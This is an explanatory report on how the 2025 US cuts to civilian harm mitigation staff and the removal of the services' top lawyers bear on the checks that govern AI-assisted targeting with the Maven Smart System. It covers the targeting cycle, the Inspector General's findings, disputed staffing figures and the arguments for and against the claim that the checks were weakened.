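# US cuts to civilian harm mitigation and the removal of senior military lawyers: effects on checks over AI-assisted targeting

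## How a US strike supported by AI is checked for civilian risk and legality

In 2025 the US Department of Defense cut most of the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm in its operations, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the armed services' most senior uniformed lawyers. American commanders now use AI software to find and rank many of their targets, and the staff and lawyers both did work that may help people catch a wrong or unlawful target before a strike. Neither the cuts nor the removals repealed any rule on military AI, but people disagree about whether they weakened the checks on AI-assisted targeting.

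Those checks exist largely because of the law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm, even in a lawful attack: verifying the target, picking a less destructive weapon, warning civilians where surprise is not essential, and calling the attack off if the facts change.

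American headquarters carry out these duties through the joint targeting cycle, whose six phases run from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out the steps. Some details may have changed, because the Joint Staff issued a new edition in September 2024, one of several manuals it updated with lessons on civilian harm, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). Staffs compress the cycle for fleeting targets, such as a mobile launcher, and follow it more fully for planned ones.

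### Maven

Much of this work now happens inside the Maven Smart System (Maven), a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to use computer vision to sort drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the current version as a single map-based display that merges satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now draws on more. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box.

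Large language models came later, with Anthropic's Claude, and let staff ask questions about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reported in March 2026 that Claude was not used for geospatial tasks such as identifying objects. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the model's use and has turned to other companies.

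Every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations for a region or function) now uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the Pentagon is giving it a permanent budget line. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

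It is also officially a decision-support system, meaning that the software informs or recommends and a person decides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put targeting automation in this class in 2018 and urged commanders to automate whatever steps they could while maintaining due diligence in the analysis. The classification matters legally because DoD Directive 3000.09, the best-known US rule on military AI, governs autonomy in weapon systems and mostly doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters staff without itself releasing a weapon. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

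That boundary may become harder to draw. After talks with Palantir representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company's platform can automate the steps after approval, so that once a person approves a target, the system connects sensor to weapon. A person still makes the decision, but fewer people are involved afterwards who might notice a mistake.

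### Nomination and vetting

Suppose analysts suspect an enemy of storing missiles in a building on the edge of a town. At CENTCOM, the building would enter the targeting cycle through the intelligence directorate in Tampa, Florida, which keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Maven may supply the first clue. In an example from The Economist, an Iranian mentions on the messaging app Telegram that a missile launcher drove past their house, and Maven can match the remark with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios. For the building, a model might put a box around launcher-sized trucks in an image of the yard.

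An analyst then accepts or rejects the software's label. Staff open an electronic folder on the building and record where it is, what it does for the enemy and why its loss would serve the commander's objectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a building's physical characteristics, such as size and shape, from its functional ones, meaning what happens there and what it contributes. The senses or sensors can generally detect physical characteristics, but the Joint Chiefs warn that function is often hard to determine and takes careful reasoning from known facts.

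This limits how much anyone should rely on a detection. A yellow box around a truck is evidence only about the truck. The building behind it may hold missiles, or it may have held them three years ago and now hold a clinic. A person has to infer which is true from several sources of different ages, or at least approve that inference.

The next step is vetting, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff made optional. Intelligence agencies examine the folder and comment on whether it describes the building correctly. Commanders request vetting when a target has a high risk of being mischaracterized or may serve civilians as well as the military, since vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Vetting is meant to make the uncertainty clear, and a commander can still strike after an unfavorable answer.

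Some of the staff the department cut in 2025 had roles at this point in the cycle. They worked in civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR), a program that began in 2022 to prevent, assess and respond to civilian harm from US operations. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* assigned red teams to help staffs avoid mistaken identifications, and civilian environment teams to inform commanders about civilian life around their operations. A red team works independently of the people who assembled the folder and looks for other explanations of the same evidence. For the suspected depot, it might ask why traffic at the gate peaks at eight each morning and stops on school holidays.

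Analysts who have spent days building a case are badly placed to question it themselves. The DoD Inspector General found that the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the most sensitive US raids and strikes, wrote its own training on cognitive bias and required it before deployment. Software adds another bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. A red team that reviews only what the screen shows would share that bias, so its value depends on having access to the raw evidence and time to examine it.

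The Economist reported that commanders consider software-assisted target banks generally reliable after almost a decade of testing, and that one officer thought such tools tended to be better than a harried human analyst at spotting civilian objects. Targets in these banks carry a confidence level that depends on the underlying data, but the DoD Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not standardized how much confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff objected that the Action Plan had called only for common terminology. Even if that is right, two commands can still interpret the same confidence level differently.

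### The no-strike list and validation

Staff also check the building against the no-strike list, which covers places protected by international law or the rules of engagement, such as schools, hospitals, religious sites and the embassies of neutral countries. CENTCOM's target database includes these lists. Maven can show civilian information on the same screen as other information, and one corps used it this way in an Army exercise in fiscal year 2024. The Department of Defense's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025) reports that observers from the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (the Center), which supports CHMR with training, data and expertise, recorded the corps's methods so that others could copy them.

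But the software can display only what someone has entered. If a clinic opened in the building last year and nobody recorded it, the map shows a depot and no protected site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe no-strike lists as continuously updated, which means someone has to keep updating them. An official told The Economist that CHMR staff inside CENTCOM help others see when changes on the ground have put a target out of date. This work was not yet mature before the cuts. By February 2025 the department had made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for producing civilian environment analysis, yet the DoD Inspector General found that the commands' intelligence products did not yet incorporate it.

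A validation board or similar body then checks whether the target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders that limit when and how US forces may use force). If it does, the building goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if special conditions apply, such as a ban on using cluster munitions there.

Military objectives are mostly distinguished from civilian objects at this step. A building counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call that last phrase essential. A school becomes a military objective when troops take up position in it, and it may regain its protection when they leave. The legal assessment therefore depends as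 much on the date of the information as on its content.

The US interprets "military action" broadly enough to cover objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, which widens the range of buildings a board may approve as targets. Rules of engagement can narrow that range, but The Economist reported that Hegseth has loosened those too. That change was separate from the staff cuts and the removals of lawyers, which makes it harder to trace a later strike to one cause.

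The board, the lawyers and the commander all rely heavily on the same intelligence. Voss points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always rests on intelligence analysis, and that judgments of proportionality and effective precautions also depend on it. Adding reviews therefore adds less protection than it appears to. Each reviewer can test the reasoning in the folder, but all of them will miss an outdated record unless someone checks the source. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that after strikes in Gaza killed civilians, checks often showed that Hamas had once used the building but had since left, and that families had moved in. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may have followed the same pattern.

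Maven could make this better or worse. It brings in new data from many sources, any of which might contradict the folder, but it also lets staff act quickly on an old entry.

### Choosing a weapon and estimating the damage

A specialist called a weaponeer then works out which munition to use and how many are needed. Maven helps match the target with a unit that can strike it. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which the software turned a detection into a targeting workflow, assessed the available assets and gave a commander options. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel as the criteria for comparing those options. These criteria concern efficiency, and the comparison of civilian risk relies on a separate assessment.

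To make a collateral damage estimate, trained and certified staff calculate how much harm a given weapon would probably do to people and buildings around the aimpoint. Software has helped with this since long before Maven. It simulates blast, heat and fragmentation and shows the result on a map as a jagged shape that staff sometimes call a "splat". The inputs include the target's size and hardness, the weapon's angle of fall, and whatever the command knows about who is nearby.

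The Department of Defense lists secondary detonations and transient civilians as gaps in the existing estimation method. Both matter in the example, because missiles stored in the building may explode after the bomb does, and the road beside the building carries people who do not live there. Late in fiscal year 2024, staff from the Center began working on both gaps with the military's munitions modelers and two national laboratories. This work was slower and less visible than challenging a particular target, and it would have improved every later estimate.

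A more basic limitation is that the calculation assumes the target has been identified correctly. If the target folder lists a clinic as a depot, the estimate may be accurate for the surrounding houses but leave out the patients. A low estimate is therefore no evidence that the identification is right.

The estimate informs the judgment of proportionality, in which a commander must weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out any decision made solely by a "mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

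Planners can also take precautions at this stage. If the estimate of civilian harm is too high, they can try a smaller weapon, another aimpoint or a time when the road is empty. A civilian environment analyst can tell them when that is. Without that knowledge, planners still have a duty to take feasible precautions, but they have fewer to choose from.

### Legal advice and the commander's approval

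Judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers, review the target at the operational headquarters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want them to be immediately available and to be consulted, preferably early, at every level of command during planning and execution. In the example, a judge advocate would ask what evidence shows that the building is a military objective today, whether the damage estimate covers the likely explosion of the missiles, and whether a less harmful option would work. The lawyer relies on the same folder, estimate and map as everyone else. Maven has a documented feature for legal and policy work, but it is for releasing intelligence to foreign partners. In the public descriptions, people still judge whether a strike is legal.

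Lawyers advise on a strike, but the commander decides whether to carry it out. A former American commander told The Economist that a lawyer reviewing targets sets out the consequences of a strike rather than forbidding it, and that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander". This means that no lawyer at CENTCOM ever held a veto that someone could take away, and that legal advice works only if lawyers are willing to give it when it is unwelcome and commanders are willing to hear it.

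The lawyers Hegseth removed in 2025 were Judge Advocates General. Each is the most senior judge advocate of a service, heads its legal corps and advises its civilian and military leaders in Washington. They do not approve individual targets, so removing them leaves the legal review of each target formally unchanged. Their influence comes earlier, through work such as guidance. According to the Department of Defense, the Army Judge Advocate General's staff were drafting common guidance for all the services on how to investigate civilian harm, with help from the Center. The removals could affect strikes only through guidance of this kind, or by changing how risky lawyers in the field think it is to give candid advice.

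After receiving the advice, the commander approves, rejects or changes a prioritized list of targets. At CENTCOM, the plans directorate assembles the material into a war plan, and the operations directorate breaks the plan into orders to aircrews, typically two days ahead. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, has said that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's March 2026 article *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Public accounts don't contradict Cooper, but they don't show how much thought goes into each decision.

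The pace gives some reason for concern. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although that rate alone is little evidence of how much care was taken, because planned targets may have been reviewed months before the war. Figures from two generals give stronger reason for concern. A former NATO general told The Economist that work that used to take dozens of people tens of hours could be cut to two minutes, and a European general spoke of going from ten targets a day to 300, with hopes of 3,000.

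CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without losing rigor. Its main evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This is a large gain in productivity, but the comparison includes no error rate, and it also means that far fewer people see each target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, who worries that approval could become a formality as people come to rely on the machine. Little measurement supports either position. Both make it more important to know who, apart from the people producing targets, still has time to question those targets.

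### The strike and the assessment afterwards

The duty to check continues after a strike is approved. Units that receive the order plan the mission in detail and confirm that the target folder still correctly describes the building and its location. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. This is the last chance to take a precaution, and it works only if new information reaches someone with the power to stop the attack. Maven lets a user order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds on the same screen, so it could carry a late warning as easily as an order, but someone must be looking for that warning.

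After the strike, staff assess whether the weapon hit and whether the building still functions. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so if half the depot is still standing, it may soon be back on the list.

Overhead footage often cannot establish whether a strike killed civilians, so this is assessed separately from damage to the target. CHMR gave this work to civilian harm assessment cells, small teams at the commands that gather evidence about reported incidents, including evidence from outside the military. In one case in fiscal year 2024, experts from the Center advised CENTCOM on interviewing a person who had reported harm by US forces. The military can use such findings to correct a target folder, add a building to the no-strike list or identify a method of identification that keeps failing. These assessments take much longer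 than a damage report, so in a fast campaign the military will tend to choose new targets before it has learned from earlier strikes.

These cells were also unfinished when the cuts came. Most commands had set one up, but the DoD Inspector General found that only a few had practiced using it and that trained staff were in short supply. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards for an assessment, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult.

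### Written rules and the capacity to carry them out

Almost all the rules in this process were still in place at the end of 2025. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), usually known as DoD Instruction 3000.17, sets policy on civilian harm for the whole Department of Defense. As of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision on an Army proposal to scrap it. Federal law still requires both such a policy and the Center, and the law of war has not changed.

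These checks require people with particular skills and access. Someone has to learn that the clinic has opened and enter it in the database. Someone with no stake in the target folder needs time to question it. A command may lose the staff who did this work even though its written duty to do it hasn't changed. A rule can also exist for years before anyone has the means to apply it, as with the untested assessment cells.

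The DoD Inspector General concluded in May 2026 that the department lacks many of the people and tools it needs to carry out its own instruction, and may fail to comply with it. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had responded to a draft in December 2025 that the department was obeying the law because it had named the senior official Congress called for and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that Congress had also set duties for the official and the Center, and asked the department for a plan showing the personnel and tools for carrying them out. Colby did not agree that the department needed one.

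## What was cut from the civilian harm program, and what remains

The program that Colby and the inspector general disagree about grew out of US strikes that killed civilians. In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a missile strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family. Seven of them were children, and one of the adults was an aid worker. Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, apologized. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, traces the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan to that strike and to a New York Times investigation of deaths from US airstrikes. A March 2019 strike on Baghuz, Syria, added to the pressure for reform. Arab News reported allegations that people in the Defense Department had tried to hide how many civilians died there, and Human Rights Watch criticized a later military review for lacking information from witnesses.

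A 2013 Joint Staff study, cited by Amnesty International USA, had already found that misidentified targets were the "primary cause" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

Congress had started to act before the Kabul strike. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, it required the department to name a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. That requirement is now a note to 10 U.S.C. 134. In 2022 Congress added 10 U.S.C. 184, which requires the department to operate the Center. Fourteen senators traced the Center to an inquiry that James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, led into civilian deaths in Iraq, in a letter to Hegseth (Ossoff, Welch and colleagues, 2025).

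Austin issued the Action Plan on 25 August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, 99 of them due by September 2023 and the rest by September 2025. Its drafters drew on nine earlier studies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the plan incorporated 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations.

The GAO also found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. In March 2024 it recommended that the department set performance goals and measures for the plan, and the department refused. So when the cuts came a year later, there was no agreed way to measure how much harm the program had prevented, which makes the effects of the cuts hard to measure too.

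The plan is not law. A legal note on its release, *Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, quotes the drafters as saying they did not mean to suggest that its actions were legally required. DoD Instruction 3000.17 has a stronger legal basis, because the department issued it in December 2023 to meet the 2018 statutory requirement. But under the instruction's terms, the department is to implement it through the plan's phases. Hegseth could therefore drop the plan without breaking a statute, but the department would then need another way to carry out the policy that the statute requires.

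### How the cuts happened

The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, found that the department had hired more than 160 people for the program by the end of 2024. A CIVIC staff member reports this figure in Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* and adds that many of the hires had become well integrated into planning and targeting.

According to a Washington Post story that Stars and Stripes carried in March 2025, officials received an order on the new administration's first day to submit plans for the Center's "disestablishment". The office was 15 months old, and 14 of its civilian staff, about half, were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. Officials offered them dismissal or a buyout, and all but two took the buyout. An Army official said that nobody had been fired and that the cuts did not target the Center specifically,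 but acknowledged that the administration had made eliminating it a priority.

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary separately sent Hegseth proposals to abolish the Center or shrink it sharply. The Army, which housed the Center, also wanted to scrap the Action Plan and Instruction 3000.17.

Hegseth meanwhile polled the combatant commanders. The fullest account is *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One and based on internal memos and unnamed officials. Hegseth gave them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff but keep the program operating, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the program. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut. The heads of the two commands responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations declined all three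 and asked to keep the full program. The Joint Staff also disagreed with the Army's view that the program was redundant.

ProPublica slightly overstates the result when it reports that every commander rebuffed the idea of cutting the program. Nine of them picked an option that would remove about two-thirds of the staff, though keeping everyone was not among the options. The poll is good evidence that no commander wanted the program abolished, but weaker evidence of how large a program most of them wanted. CENTCOM asked to keep all 16 of its staff, said it needed at least nine to function, and warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

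Hegseth never announced a decision, but the program shrank. An official at one command told the DoD Inspector General that the command had largely shed its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a program that might soon change significantly. The steering committee of senior officials that ran the program met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024, then stopped meeting.

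The cuts overlapped with the US air campaign in Yemen, which ran from March to May 2025. During the campaign, the Center advised CENTCOM on how far to trust local organizations that reported civilian harm. It also planned to send staff to reinforce CENTCOM's civilian harm assessment cell, but the campaign ended before anyone went.

In a letter of 2 May 2025, Ossoff and colleagues reminded Hegseth that the law required him to operate the Center and that neither he nor the president had authority to abolish it. On 29 May the department asked Congress to repeal 10 U.S.C. 184. Congress had not done so when the inspector general reported a year later. The department could do much more through its budget. Its fiscal 2026 request, submitted in June 2025, cut the program's funding and eliminated positions at the combatant commands, the armed services, the Joint Staff and the policy office.

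### Money and tools

The program cost little by Pentagon standards. Officials told ProPublica that the Center cost $7 million a year and all civilian harm work across the commands about $80 million. According to Just Security, a joint assessment in 2024 put the need at $72.8 million a year. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided $11.6 million under the label "conflict operations analysis", even though the department had asked for cuts. CIVIC could not determine whether the department spent that money on civilian harm work. The request for fiscal year 2027 appears to contain no dedicated funding.

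Army officials told the inspector general that they had halted all their civilian harm activities. These included the school that trained red teams, which the Army had restarted in August 2023 and later gave up for lack of money. By January 2026 the Joint Staff and the Center were exploring whether a research center at the University at Albany could provide the training instead.

Another was a data management platform, which would have stored standardized reports of civilian harm from across the military. The department planned to start using it on 1 October 2025. The platform was meant to help the Center fulfill three of its nine purposes under 10 U.S.C. 184, including keeping a repository of civilian harm data. It is not clear how close the platform was to working, because the inspector general describes it as on track in February 2025 but also reports that user testing had found it unusable,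 with serious problems in its interfaces and its handling of data. The Army stopped paying for it before any command could rely on it. The military still has no common record that would show whether the same kind of mistake keeps recurring, and the Center has had to look at whether existing software could be used instead.

### How many people left

The Center's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, seven civilians and two service members, according to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense). Two officials confirmed in July 2026 that the Center still had nine people, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

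Accounts of the wider program agree about the direction and rough scale of the cuts but not about the exact numbers.

| Group | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | About 40 (January 2025) | 9 (September 2025) | Department of War |
| The Center | Nearly 40 | 7 (mid-2026) | Just Security |
| The Center | About 30 (March 2025) | Not given | Stars and Stripes |
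| Whole program | A little under 200 | Around two dozen, some part-time (February 2026) | Defense One |
| Whole program | More than 160 hired (end of 2024) | 10 percent of original size (mid-2026) | Just Security |
| CENTCOM's team | 16 (early 2025) | 1 (February 2026) | Defense One |
| CENTCOM's team | 10 | 1 (by mid-2026) | The Intercept, citing Adm. Cooper |

The figures for the Center's staff probably differ partly because they count different people. The figure of 40 includes contractors and service members. The Post reported that 14 people made up about half the civilian workforce, which implies about 28 civilians, close to the figure of about 30. Just Security's figure of seven matches the number of civilians among the nine remaining staff in the Center's own count. The Center's annual report describes the loss as about two-thirds of its staff, but a drop from 40 to nine is more than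 three-quarters.

The size of the whole program depends on whether one counts posts, people hired, or everyone who did some of the work. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it had only two posts for civilian harm and that other staff worked on it as a side duty. A count of dedicated posts leaves those people out. The figure of two dozen includes part-time staff, which may be why it is slightly above 10 percent of either starting total.

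CENTCOM's team began with 16 people in one account and ten in another, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. The larger number may include vacant posts, or people who had left by the time Cooper described the team. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because in both accounts the team ended up with one person, when CENTCOM had said it needed nine.

### The inspector general's evaluation

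The DoD Inspector General's report of 13 May 2026 is the most thorough record of the program's condition. The office began the evaluation on its own initiative in October 2024, before Trump returned to the White House, and finished it in September 2025. Evaluators asked each part of the department for evidence on the actions assigned to it, visited the Center and the Joint Special Operations Command, and interviewed nine outside organizations. They judged the plan as it stood in February 2025, then revised that judgment in July.

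The report's main finding was that by February 2025 the department had "mostly completed" seven of the 11 objectives and partially completed the other four. An appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partially complete, and the report does not explain the difference.

"Mostly complete" is also better read as a forecast that the department was on course to finish than as a measure of work already done. An objective earned the label if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. An action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the offices responsible for it had finished or were expected to finish by the end of fiscal year 2025, even if they were running late. In principle, an objective could be labeled mostly complete before any of its actions was finished.

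Some objectives also bore more directly on the choice of targets than others. The objective of establishing the Center was mostly complete, but the one on misidentified targets and cognitive bias, which included the red teams, was only partially complete even before the cuts took effect. Three of ten combatant commands could show that they had partly taken the civilian environment into account in their operational or contingency plans.

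By July 2025 the evaluators had changed the status of all 11 objectives to "at risk", because at least one office responsible for each had stopped work. None was fully implemented by the end of September, when the plan was due to finish. The Joint Staff disputed part of this, pointing out that the first objective was to set up the steering committee, which had declared that objective complete in December 2024. The inspector general stood by its conclusion, replying that the Joint Staff had supplied no further evidence.

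The plan also failed for reasons other than the cuts. Fourteen parts of the department told the evaluators that they had struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee did not assign lead offices for the plan's actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, and some assignments were as vague as "combatant commands". A policy official admitted that the software for tracking progress held incomplete and inaccurate data. The evaluators could not check this directly because policy officials refused them access to the software. The officials also refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting.

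The program might therefore have missed its September 2025 deadline even with its staff intact. In February 2025, before accounting for the cuts, the evaluators had already judged ten of the 133 actions to be at risk of missing it. The program could still have caught up if work had continued, but much of the department had stopped working on it by that summer.

### The dispute over the law

Some critics have gone further than the inspector general, who warned only that the department may not comply with its own instruction. Just Security's article describes the report as revealing violations of policy and law. ProPublica quotes Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, telling the Army secretary in May 2026, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm".

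The Joint Staff supported Colby's position that a named official and a staffed Center were enough, and asked the inspector general to write that the department was continuing to meet its statutory requirements. The inspector general based its answer on the official's duties, which include making sure that the policy provides for specific functions, such as uniform standards for recording data, ways to investigate allegations and respond to harm, and the sharing of lessons.

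Colby is right that the official and the Center both exist, and the inspector general cites no minimum number of staff in either law. But the laws describe work to be done, and his reply did not show who would do it. The Center's annual report claims progress in each of the Center's statutory purposes during fiscal year 2025, but it also records that work on the data repository, which falls under two of those purposes, had stalled. The inspector general marked its recommendation for a compliance plan as unresolved and asked for a fuller answer by 12 June 2026.

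### What survived

The two statutes and Instruction 3000.17 remain in force, as does a July 2024 instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with further guidance on applying the policy. The Center's annual report also lists a 2016 executive order on civilian casualties among the policies the department maintained in 2025.

The 2024 edition of *JP 3-60* also survives, as do the seven other manuals the Joint Staff updated that year. But the inspector general notes that joint doctrine is official advice and does not bind commanders as a directive would. A commander who lacks the analysts to look for civilians near a target therefore violates no order by skipping that step, even if doctrine calls for it.

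Some expertise also remains. The Center trained 212 people across the government during fiscal year 2025 in the basics of mitigating and responding to civilian harm, and it put the program's guidance and teaching materials in an online library for department staff. In June 2025, with the cuts well under way, it taught a weeklong classified course for people who assess reports of civilian harm, attended by staff from CENTCOM and three other regional commands. It also kept building AI tools for analyzing civilian life around military operations.

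Some commanders used their own authority to keep part of their teams. The annual report says that certain commands retained some staff and activities, but it does not name those commands or say how many people they kept. Just Security reports that several commands lost their whole team, while others kept one person.

The remaining staff's influence is disputed. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Center until the department forced him out, told The Intercept that the department had kept a small part of the program mainly so that it could claim to be following the law. He said the Center now had little or no influence on operations. A current defense official agreed. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but he also praised the people still there, and his complaint was that commands were not using their work.

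The way two commands handled reports of civilian harm suggests that the gaps are practical as well as bureaucratic. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to give Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send it to the Center. At CENTCOM, Cooper told a Senate committee that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told a House committee that he had spent the weekend assessing them with his team. Department policy already required CENTCOM to look into such reports, but it did so only after a senator asked about them.

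### The proposal to bring some of it back

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a new memo with a single proposal, to restart the program with 70 full-time staff. According to Defense One, all the regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Officials told the outlet that the move would give the work more weight and make it easier to cooperate with the Navy and Air Force, which were doing most of the fighting. It would also take the Center out of the Army, which had asked to abolish it. The commanders Hegseth had polled a year earlier endorsed the plan.

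The seventy people Colby proposed would be about 35 percent of the original program. That is roughly what would have remained under the 65 percent cut that nine commanders, a majority, chose in early 2025, before the department made much deeper cuts.

Rebuilding would still take time, because many of the experienced people have left and the department's slow hiring had delayed the program even when it had money and political support. Colby's stated reasons for the smaller program also mainly concerned work done after strikes: investigating harm, reporting to Congress and paying those affected. It is unclear from the published account how many of the 70 would work on red teams or civilian environment analysis, where they could question a target before an attack.

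Other signs suggested that a revival was unlikely. In September 2026 the International Contact Group on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which the United States had helped to found three years earlier, met at NATO headquarters in Belgium. *Empty Seat* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that no American delegation attended. The Department of Defense's undated *Readout of International Contact Group Meeting on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* lists the United States among ten countries at an earlier meeting. Britain and the Netherlands now lead the group. The American absence does not directly affect the country's targeting, but it cuts the department off from one place where allies compare methods.

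No decision by Hegseth on the restoration proposal appears to have become public by early December 2026. Congress could force a decision through the annual defense bills. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 authorization bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). CIVIC wants Congress to fund specific posts and to require a civilian harm official at every operational command.

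Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the military, and the whole program at its height cost less than 0.01 percent of that. Colby told the inspector general that a review of the department's civilian harm policy, which would cover Instruction 3000.17, should be finished by 31 December 2026.

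## The main views on whether the checks were weakened

Hardly anyone disputes that the civilian harm staff shrank or that the written rules survived. The disagreement is about how much the rules protect civilians without the staff, and how much the staff and the senior lawyers contributed in the first place. Many critics think the checks on targeting are now weaker. Hegseth and other defenders of the changes think the checks that matter are still in place. Some others, most of them sympathetic to the critics, say the civilian harm program was unfinished and military lawyers could never stop a determined commander, which suggests there was less to lose than either side assumes.

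Most participants in this debate are arguing about American strikes in general. AI is relevant mainly because Maven lets a smaller staff produce more targets, which makes it more important who is left to question those targets.

### The case that the checks are weaker

Wes Bryant is the most prominent advocate of this view. He called in thousands of strikes as a special operations controller before he became the Center's chief of civilian harm assessments. CIVIC, Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch broadly agree with him, as do Democrats in Congress such as Adam Smith, Jason Crow and Elizabeth Warren. In steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

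1. Commanders are striking more targets, faster, partly because AI finds and ranks them.
2. People catch mistakes before a strike only if some of them know where the civilians are, and if lawyers are willing to give unwelcome advice.
3. In 2025 the department cut the staff who supplied that knowledge and removed the services' top lawyers.
4. The same written rules therefore protect civilians less than they did.

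The rise in strikes is well documented, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to AI. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that, even before the war with Iran, US forces had carried out more strikes since Trump's return than in all four years under Joe Biden. In Somalia, monitors counted 21 US strikes in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. Hegseth had also let commanders approve strikes that once needed higher-level approval, which would have raised the numbers with or without Maven. Whatever the cause, the people who check targets have more work to do.

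AI might also make strikes more accurate. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led CENTCOM during Trump's first term, made this point to Fadel in *Pentagon closing offices focused on reducing civilian casualties*, citing Israel's attempts to use AI for precision. Fadel replied that critics blame an Israeli targeting system for also targeting people who are not in Hamas, and Votel conceded that this was always possible. He wanted the department to have the software and keep the civilian harm staff.

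Former staff told ProPublica that once the order came to plan a campaign against Iran, probably months before the war, they would have begun mapping the country's infrastructure and the movements of ordinary Iranians. They would also have checked and updated the no-strike list.

Some officials who defend the department's record accept that this help matters. At his confirmation hearing, Colby agreed with Warren that commanders make better decisions when they are trained to avoid civilian casualties, and that they need legal advice they can trust. Madison Hunke, who manages CIVIC's US program, included his answers in a 2025 collection of such statements. Nominees have an incentive to agree with senators, so his agreement is weak evidence.

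The Joint Staff's comments to the DoD Inspector General in January 2026 are better evidence. The Joint Staff insisted that the department was obeying the law. In the same document, it asked the inspector general to name the Joint Staff as the source of a warning that the cuts raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and that misidentifying targets wastes munitions. Most of the warning's wording came from an earlier Joint Staff "reclama", a military request that a superior reconsider a decision. Both positions can be true, because a department can obey the law and still make more mistakes than it used to.

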